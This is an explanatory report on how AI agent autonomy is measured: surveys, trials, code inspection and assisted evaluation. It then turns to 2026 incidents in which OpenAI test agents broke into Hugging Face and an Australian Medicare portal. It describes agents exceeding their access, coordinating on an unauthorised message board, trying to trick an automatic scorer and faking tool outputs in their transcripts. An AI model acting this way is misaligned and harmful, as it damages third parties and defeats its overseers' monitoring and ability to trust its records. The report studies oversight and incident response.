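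He and colleagues observed a bottleneck more directly. At their company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge or closure, after adjusting for author, month and size. The company coped mainly by letting more work bypass human reviewers.

Some of the extra code may also be waste. Agents often write more lines than a job needs, which would inflate the top rows of the table without producing anything for users, but would explain less of the gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues' data exclude activity that developers later deleted and work that never left a side branch, so the study probably understates how much work people threw away.

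Delay is also a plausible cause, because the effect on releases built up gradually after adoption, as it would if software took months to finish. The marketplace data cover barely a year in which agents were widely used, and three months is a short time for an unknown app to find users. If delay were the main cause, releases and use should catch up in later data, whereas wasted code would never be released.

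A count of releases can also miss useful work. If a team that publishes a new version every month put twice as many improvements into each one, its commits would double and its number of releases would not change, even though no work was wasted, blocked or late. Distinguishing larger releases from wasted or delayed work requires knowing what each release contains.

### A case outside software

The evidence from books concerns AI writing in general and includes no agent logs. According to Demirer and colleagues, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Readers still benefited, because many niche books with small audiences added up to a substantial gain. Demirer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in apps and did not find it, but the books finding means that a fall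 in average quality is not enough to conclude that the additional work was worthless.

### An identifier that lasts from action to product

Joining logs to later results would be much easier if one identifier followed the work through every system. For the checkout page, this would take four links:

1. The scaffold writes the run's number into the commit message and the commit's identifier into the log.
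2. The pull request keeps both numbers. This matters because teams often combine several commits when they merge, and the combined commit gets a new identifier.
3. The release record lists the pull requests it contains.
4. A revert or defect report names the pull request that caused the problem.

A researcher could then count how many of an agent's changes reached a release, how long each waited for review, and how many the team later undid. The records should also show which lines people rewrote before the merge, so that the researcher doesn't credit or blame the agent for a colleague's edits.

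Downloads are harder to connect to a run because a person downloads the whole product, not one change. To learn whether the new checkout page helped, the shop could show it to a random half of its customers and compare sales between the two groups, then use the identifier to connect the result to the run.

The shared identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose would also work for payments. If the bank returned a payment three days later, the company could trace it to the run that sent it and correct both the ledger entry and the count of successful runs.

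## What surveys, experiments and code inspection can check

Researchers can also test different parts of a claim about autonomy without the company's log. They can survey the people who work with an agent, run an experiment that controls how much help it gets, or read the code that determines when it has to stop for a person.

### Asking the people who use agents

Employees know things that a log may omit, such as whether they read an agent's result before using it. Their answers are less reliable when they have to imagine something, such as how long a task would have taken without AI.

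Anthropic relied on a question of this kind in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had outgrown most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffold and tools.

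METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May 2026, found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

METR also considered the sample too small. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had given the lowest answer, up to 17% of its staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

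The framing may have encouraged low answers too. Respondents read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, one of the company's AI safety levels. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR rated the framing and the sample size as minor issues and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

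Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Because Anthropic followed up only with people who gave high answers, the number of low answers could rise but not fall. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But one of the five never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

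METR objected more broadly that AI could greatly accelerate research without replacing researchers. If agents did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the research direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. For future surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either adding a "<1%" option or letting respondents enter any percentage.

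METR expected Anthropic to revise its report to disclose the missing answer and specify that the question concerned "modest" scaffold improvements. These changes would make the description of the survey more accurate without strengthening the survey itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but made no redactions. Its August risk report covers automated research again. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

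Imagined comparisons are also a problem in larger surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The difference matters because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them quicker to do. Suppose a researcher used to do 40 hours of important work a week. With AI, she finishes the same work in 30 hours and spends the other ten building a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She now does 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so her speed has tripled. If the dashboard is only as useful as ten hours of her important work, the value of her output has risen by a factor of 1.25.

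The median reported change in speed was threefold, while the medians for three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may differ from other technical workers. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers rather than the employees whose output they want to assess.

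Neither measure shows how independently an agent worked, because a person could produce twice as much value while approving every step. A survey about autonomy has to include a direct question about supervision, and the wording of that question can determine the answer.

Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, reports 98 interviews across eleven teams at a software company. One team used a different questionnaire from the other ten, and some of those ten had extra questions. The answers on use, capability and human control came from different groups:

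| Question | People asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you use AI? (0 to 5) | 33, in one team | 31 answered 4 or 5 |
| How often do you use AI? (0 to 5) | 65, mostly in the other ten teams | 36 answered 4 or 5 |
| Can the agent execute actions? | 33, in one team | 32 chose at least one, such as editing files |
| Does it act with or without human control? | 10, on another form | 1 unsupervised, 3 with approval, 2 no, 4 unsure |

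A company could use the third row to claim that 97% of staff have agents that can act, or the fourth to claim that only 10% let agents act unsupervised. Both figures can be true, because the capability question didn't measure whether people used the abilities they listed or how closely they supervised the agent. Even the frequency scores are not fully comparable, because a 5 meant "Most working days" on ten forms and several times a day on the other.

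The four "unsure" answers suggest that some people could not describe how the agents around them were supervised, although ten people are too few to show how common this is. Company rules might not have helped, since 59 of the 65 people asked about AI policy were unaware of one or unclear about its details.

Verì is cautious about all of these results. An employee of the company conducted every interview, took notes without recording the calls, and spoke with those who were available and willing. Colleagues may have been reluctant to admit that they let an agent act unsupervised. A company would get better evidence on questions such as "did you check this result?" by asking about a randomly chosen task soon after it ended and letting staff answer anonymously.

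### Trials of AI assistance

An experiment can test people's impressions of AI against measured results. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one. They defined the effect on time as:

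S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI prohibited) − 1

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced that time by 20%. Their measured time was 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR cited this gap of almost 40 percentage points between belief and measurement when it questioned Anthropic's staff survey.

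The developers reported their own working times, so the measurement was not completely independent of them. Most also recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of the recordings in detail.

The 19% slowdown is a dated result from developers who mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in projects they knew exceptionally well. The paper warned against applying it to other settings or later models.

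METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the new data unreliable because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

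An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 40 minutes on five of them and nothing on the others, so it reduces the total time by a third. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the six tasks left in the trial would take six hours by hand, and AI saves only 40 minutes, or 11%.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. The size of the effect is also hard to determine because developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the condition without AI.

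METR (2026) estimated time savings from the Claude Code transcripts of seven of its employees. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but they covered only tasks on which the employees chose to use the agent. METR describes them as a soft upper bound on the real gain. Experienced developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but neither the trial nor the transcripts established by how much.

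METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, tasks that the researchers choose, and trials that assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The last design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but those who least want to work without AI could still refuse to join.

These trials test whether access to AI changes how long people take. They do not test whether an agent can work alone, because developers could direct it as closely as they liked or not use it at all. To test that, an experiment would have to control how much people help the agent instead of whether they have access to AI.

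### Agents that attempted a whole research project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, restricted human help over several days. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper that the agents could not find online, then asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result. They call this a "shadow evaluation".

For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing power for experiments. The first question was how language models' personas are structured and whether people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tabular data can handle.

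The agents searched the literature, repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. The original authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The reviewers found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported.

The agents began with hypotheses similar to those of the human researchers but abandoned them after small tests. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the required kind could work. An AI reviewer accepted none of the agents' drafts, yet the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

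Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents did all the engineering without human help. Their own list of interventions shows how much this depends on the definition of help:

1. They changed the scaffold after a software fault began to crash the agents' sessions.
2. They extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents had submitted drafts.
3. They asked the agents to rewrite the papers because the text was incomprehensible.

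The modified scaffold restarted the session automatically 14 times in one run and five times in the other. These restarts were technical help during the work, although they had nothing to do with the research questions. If a person had restarted the sessions by hand, an intervention count would have been 19 higher for the same help.

The results also show why predictions are a poor substitute for a test. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed 12 of their coauthors. Nine of the 11 who answered an engineering question expected the agents to hit errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the scaffold fault. The group was better at predicting how well the agents would do the research itself. Ten of 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would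 merit at least a "weak accept".

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several core team members disclose, as a possible bias, that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The original authors spent much longer than six days on their papers, but the agents left some of their budgets unused, so time is less likely to have been the main problem.

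A repeat of the tables experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's scaffold, and the agent made most of the same mistakes. It found a more realistic dataset but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The shadow evaluations are therefore good evidence that these agents could do long stretches of engineering alone, and some evidence that they could not yet direct a research project well. The evaluations do not contradict Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research work, because that level allows people to supervise and correct the agent, and much of the work may be more routine.

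### Reading the code that controls an agent

Experiments with agents are expensive and can be risky if the agents have access to real systems. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, propose scoring the scaffold's code without running the agent. They consider the impact the agent could have, which depends on its possible actions and its environment, and the oversight that the developers have built in.

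Three raters tried the code inspection method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They searched each application's code for particular settings and scored its autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes.

| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Applications scored high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Isolated, with limits on access | Internet and the local computer | 7 |
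| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents | 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Observability | Displays or explanations for users | No logs | 0 |

AutoGen's "human_input_mode" setting determines whether the agent asks for human input after every step ("always") or does not wait for a person once it has started ("never"). A rater can check the setting in minutes, whereas a log would have to cover many runs before anyone could be confident that the agent never asks.

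The raters did not always agree. Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for human involvement, but only 0.30 for actions. If chance would produce 40% agreement, a kappa of 0.30 means the raters agreed 58% of the time. Actions were hard to score partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks.

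Even a setting that raters read correctly can be misleading. When it is set to "always", the agent may still continue after a delay if the developer has set an automatic reply. One agent may also consult the user while several others work without anyone watching. Two of the applications had roughly this arrangement, yet one received the lowest autonomy score for human involvement and the other the highest.

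Code inspection is most useful for testing claims about what an agent can do without permission. If a company says that a person approves every payment, an inspector can look for a route to the payment tool that bypasses approval. If there is one, the safeguard is incomplete, even if no agent has used that route. But the code cannot show how often people approve payments, whether they read what they approve, or whether the agent succeeds. The inspector also needs to know that the company runs the version inspected, with the same settings.

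### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a useful preliminary check but object that it leaves out interactions between the agent and its user. In their own test, an "assisted evaluation", a user stands by to help the agent and records the help given. Help is added in stages until the agent reaches a chosen success threshold.

In this invented example, an agent attempts the same set of tasks three times:

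| Help allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Approvals | 71% |
| Approvals and consultation | 84% |

With a threshold of 80%, the agent needs consultation, which is level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A threshold of 70% would put it at level 4 and 60% at level 5, so a published level means little without the threshold.

The improvement between rounds may also be partly luck, since each round gives the agent another attempt. Testers could check this by repeating the round without help. They should also use the same helper, or helpers with similar skill, because an expert's advice could help the agent finish a task when a beginner's would not.

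The method could require five full rounds of testing for an agent that needs constant direction. To shorten the testing, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the testers expect the agent to pass, then adding or removing help. Another AI model can play the user, which is cheaper than using people, but the model may not behave as people do.

Recording the least help an agent needs can reveal risks that testing it alone would miss. Feng and colleagues describe one agent that can earn money alone and another that fails alone but succeeds once a user gives a simple approval. A test without users would classify only the first as capable, although the two pose similar risks.

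### Testing the claim that an agent completed 80% of tasks without help

The figures in this last example are invented. An accounting firm gives its agent 1,000 tasks in a month. The log records 800 of them as ending in "success" with no human action after the initial request, so the firm announces that its agent completed 80% of tasks without help. Outside researchers then test the claim in four ways.

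| Method | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | Tasks that staff say they did not correct | 60% |
| Experiment | Tasks completed correctly when nobody may help | 55% |
| Code inspection | Tasks for which the code requires a person | All payments, or 30% of tasks |
| Assisted evaluation | Least help needed to complete 80% correctly | Approvals |

For the survey, the researchers choose 100 of the 800 supposedly unassisted tasks at random and ask the staff about each one. Staff say that they corrected the results of 25 and read the results of another 30 without changing them. If staff corrected 25% of all 800 tasks, 600 went uncorrected, or 60% of the month's work. If reading a result also counts as help, the share falls to 36%. These shares may be lower than the firm's 80% because the log missed human work, or because staff remember helping more than they did.

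In the experiment, the researchers give the agent 200 randomly chosen new tasks and forbid anyone to help. Independent accountants judge 110 of the results correct, or 55%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That is clearly below 80%, but it doesn't necessarily mean the agent lacks ability.

The code inspection helps explain the low score. The scaffold requires approval for every payment, and 60 of the 200 tasks were payments. The agent could not finish any of these because nobody was allowed to approve them. It completed 110 of the other 140, or 79%.

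The inspection also exposes a problem with the firm's log. If the month included 300 payments and each needed approval, at most 700 tasks could have finished without a person. Either the log omitted at least 100 approvals, the firm was running different code, or someone had granted permission in advance and the log recorded the approvals as automatic.

In the assisted evaluation, the researchers repeat the 200 tasks and allow approvals but no other help. The agent completes 160 correctly, or 80%. If "help" means advice or corrections, the firm's figure would fairly describe how often the agent succeeds, but not if "help" includes approvals.

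If the experiment had instead produced 90%, with no human help and no approval rule, the likely explanation would have been that staff often stepped in when the agent didn't need them, so it could have worked more autonomously than it did. Before concluding this, the researchers would have to rule out that their 200 tasks were easier than the firm's usual work.

The results of the survey and the assisted evaluation still differ. Staff corrected a quarter of the supposedly finished work, while the accountants accepted 80% of results without corrections. The staff may have changed work that was already acceptable, or the accountants may have missed mistakes that the staff would have caught. The researchers could find out by giving the accountants unlabeled original and corrected versions of the same tasks and asking them to identify any errors.

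## What outside records and outside reviewers have added

In 2026, agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests. The affected organisations had their own records, so these incidents show what can be missing from an AI company's logs and what outside records can add.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the attack earlier that week by connecting several suspicious signals. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model had produced them.

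The attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had already received several warnings about its agents. These warnings appear in two OpenAI documents, its technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
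| Late May | One team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the messages' significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and let it continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal server; staff found that someone had taken control of it | Staff took the server offline and cancelled credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
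| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of Hugging Face's announcement | It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

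The companies made the connection by matching records. When OpenAI reported the credentials, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account where the agents had stored files. OpenAI's investigators had found the same account. Neither company's log would have been enough alone, because Hugging Face could see the attack but not who ran the agents, and OpenAI had not recognised the attack in its own records.

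In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents concerned activity inside OpenAI and came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

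A log is of little use as a safeguard unless someone reads it in time, and even that isn't always enough. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff investigated the alert, identified the test responsible and decided they didn't need to stop it. One plausible reason is that network scanning looks normal during a hacking test. The people handling the July failure also didn't know what another team had learned in May.

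OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates the monitor's performance, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve detection of the same kinds of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that OpenAI had not used to improve the monitor, and would also count false alarms during ordinary runs.

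The records were much more useful after the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It found them in logs on a computing service the agents had used and matched them to records from its own platform. The logs helped Hugging Face establish a timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

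Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Anyone planning to use an AI model to review agents' logs after an incident should check beforehand that the model will accept them.

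### The breach of a Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the affected organisation had not noticed the breach. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

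OpenAI had noted the breach internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency opened it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the security flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

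The four-week gap between OpenAI's internal note and its email resulted from a choice, not a logging failure. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information.

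Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why government systems failed to detect the breach. A researcher who looked for agent incidents only in victims' reports would therefore have found the Hugging Face intrusion but missed this one. The same researcher would have missed both by relying only on what OpenAI had noticed before it searched its records.

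Once Services Australia knew when and where to look, it reviewed its own logs to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI reported. This check is useful because OpenAI's statement that it found no evidence the agent accessed patient records depends on OpenAI's logs being complete. The portal's logs may also have gaps, particularly if Services Australia had never set them up to detect this kind of intrusion.

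The number of known incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. By the time of the Australian hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. These figures count slightly different things, but a wider search probably explains at least part of the difference. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. A company that spent less might report fewer incidents only because it had read fewer of its logs.

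Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. To judge that answer, an outsider would need to know how many runs Anthropic searched and how reliably its search finds such cases. Anthropic could measure that reliability by planting records of known break-ins in the data and checking how many the search finds.

### Whether the target was real

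In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Tests of hacking ability are supposed to run on systems built for the purpose, so the same actions can be a successful test or a real break-in, depending on the target.

An agent's log may not show whether the agent attacked a practice server or a real company. In an invented example, testers tell an agent to break into a fictional company called Alder Paper. They intend the company's web address to lead to a practice server, but a wrong network setting sends the agent's requests to a real firm with the same name. The log contains the address, the commands and the replies, which could look almost identical in both cases because a practice server is designed to reply like a real one.

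The agent's written reasoning doesn't establish where its requests went either. If the agent wrote "this is a simulation", that is evidence only of what it assumed. To trace the requests, investigators need the network settings in force at the time, a record of traffic leaving the test environment, or the real firm's logs. A scaffold could also label each target as simulated or real, but if it copied the label from the testers' plan, the label would be wrong whenever a target they had planned to simulate was real.

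This limits what anyone can conclude from a count of dangerous actions. Anthropic had the same problem with its usage data. A monitor that treats every attack during a hacking test as expected will miss a misconfigured test, while one that treats every attack as real will send staff many false alarms. A separate alert for traffic that leaves the test network would be more useful than interpreting the agent's commands more accurately.

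### What outside reviewers found

OpenAI invited three researchers to examine how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at the company. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They read about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission.

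OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Around 700 joined the attack without any person telling them to, but they were not independent of each other. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

An autonomy statistic based on human involvement would count all nine runs as autonomous, which is correct in the sense that no person directed the attack. But it would not show which agent gave the assignment. Investigators had to combine the transcripts with the message board to find that out, and someone who read only one of these runs might attribute the plan to the agent that carried it out. For the same reason, 700 autonomous runs are not evidence that 700 agents each decided to attack Hugging Face.

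The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' aims. OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks were impossible. In its August report, OpenAI still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Both explanations involve cheating, but they suggest different remedies, because hiding the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to trick the scorer.

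At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, were false because they contained tool calls that agents had faked. One transcript shows a command that should have returned "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The reviewers found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler fakes. The agents whose reasoning they read were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not human investigators.

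OpenAI's technical report says that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The reviewers say that agents did alter outputs in the transcripts they received. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a record separate from those transcripts, but an outsider would have to compare the two to confirm this. A hash chain would not have helped, since it does not detect entries that are false when written. Investigators could compare the transcript with a separate record of what the computer executed, if that record were kept where the agent could not change it.

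### How far the review reached

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could not show how common the behaviour was. The reviewers went back to OpenAI twice after finding gaps in the data, and OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped.

To test how complete the data were, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that posted each one. They estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, the share they could read was a little over 90%. This is a good check on whether the transcripts matched the message board, but both records came from OpenAI, and the reviewers could not search its systems themselves.

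The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers developed a method for estimating them. According to a LessWrong post about the investigators' evidence, they tested this method against only 20 known times. That may be enough to order the main stages of the attack, but it leaves more doubt about which of two agents acted first when they acted minutes apart.

Nobody could read all of this material in six days, so the reviewers relied heavily on AI, using about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI provided for free. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own view of its actions. The reviewers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples by hand, but also found that changing their instructions to the model improved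 its analysis. Their conclusions about the attack's main events are therefore stronger than their account of how particular agents reasoned.

The investigation covered an agreed period that ended on 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out. As a result, their work does not confirm OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings in May, June and July, or why nobody stopped the tests, and that account is still a self-report.

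OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the reviewers' text, and it removed some details of how the main model had been trained and used. The reviewers negotiated the right to say at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything else that mattered to their conclusions, and they said it had not. They accepted no payment for the assessment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* still objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted a neutral investigator to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

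The criticism of the review's terms is fair, but the review still produced evidence against its host's interests. It documented faked entries in OpenAI's transcripts and gave a different explanation of the attack. A review can be valuable on the questions it covers even if the reviewers did not control its scope, as long as readers do not assume that the reviewers approved of what it left out.

### What self-driving cars can teach

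Companies that test self-driving cars have been reporting human interventions for much longer. California began requiring reports on "disengagements" in the 2010s. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails and hands back control, or when the human test driver has to take over immediately for safety. Each company counts its own disengagements and reports how many miles its cars drove.

People often used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement. The figures below come from the reports for 2019. The intervals are calculated on the assumption that disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate.

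| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | 8,300 to 49,000 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 | 11,000 to 16,100 |

Baidu appears to be ahead, but it reported only six events, so the difference could easily be chance. Even with more data, the comparison would be unreliable. A car on a wide suburban road needs less help than one in the centre of San Francisco, so a company can improve its figure by choosing easier routes. Similarly, a company can lower the number of interventions per task by giving its AI agents simpler tasks.

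Companies also had to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, because a cautious driver may take over when the car would have driven safely without help. Google's report for 2015 counted 69 disengagements in which the driver took over for safety. The company simulated what would have happened without the driver and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. The simulation results are more informative about danger than the raw count, but outsiders had to trust Google's simulation instead of its drivers' judgement.

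A ranking can also make the tests less safe, because drivers have a reason to wait longer before taking over if their company wants a low number of takeovers. An AI company that advertised a low intervention rate would put similar pressure on employees who supervise agents. The reporting duty also applied only to testing, so it excluded cars already in commercial operation, which did some of the driving that mattered most to the public.

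Crash reports added a measure of harm that did not depend on why a driver took over. California required companies to report test-car collisions that caused injury or property damage within ten days, and a federal order added nationwide crash reporting in 2021. Police, insurers and the other driver may have their own records of a crash, so it is harder for a company to leave one out. Crash counts are meaningful only when compared with mileage, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault.

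A company can also report a crash but omit the worst part. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator did not mention the dragging, although the car's video showed it. The regulator fined the company $1.5 million in 2024. Investigators therefore need the underlying record as well as the company's description of it.

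For agents, a count of human interventions is similar to a disengagement report, and a list of confirmed incidents is similar to a crash report. Both are worth having, but incident reports will probably be less complete for agents than for cars, because a serious crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person. Services Australia went almost three months without noticing any sign of the agent that had entered the Medicare portal.

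### What an outside reviewer needs

Outside checking of agents is still uncommon. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 deployed agents, found no information on third-party testing for 23 of them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR argues companies should systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

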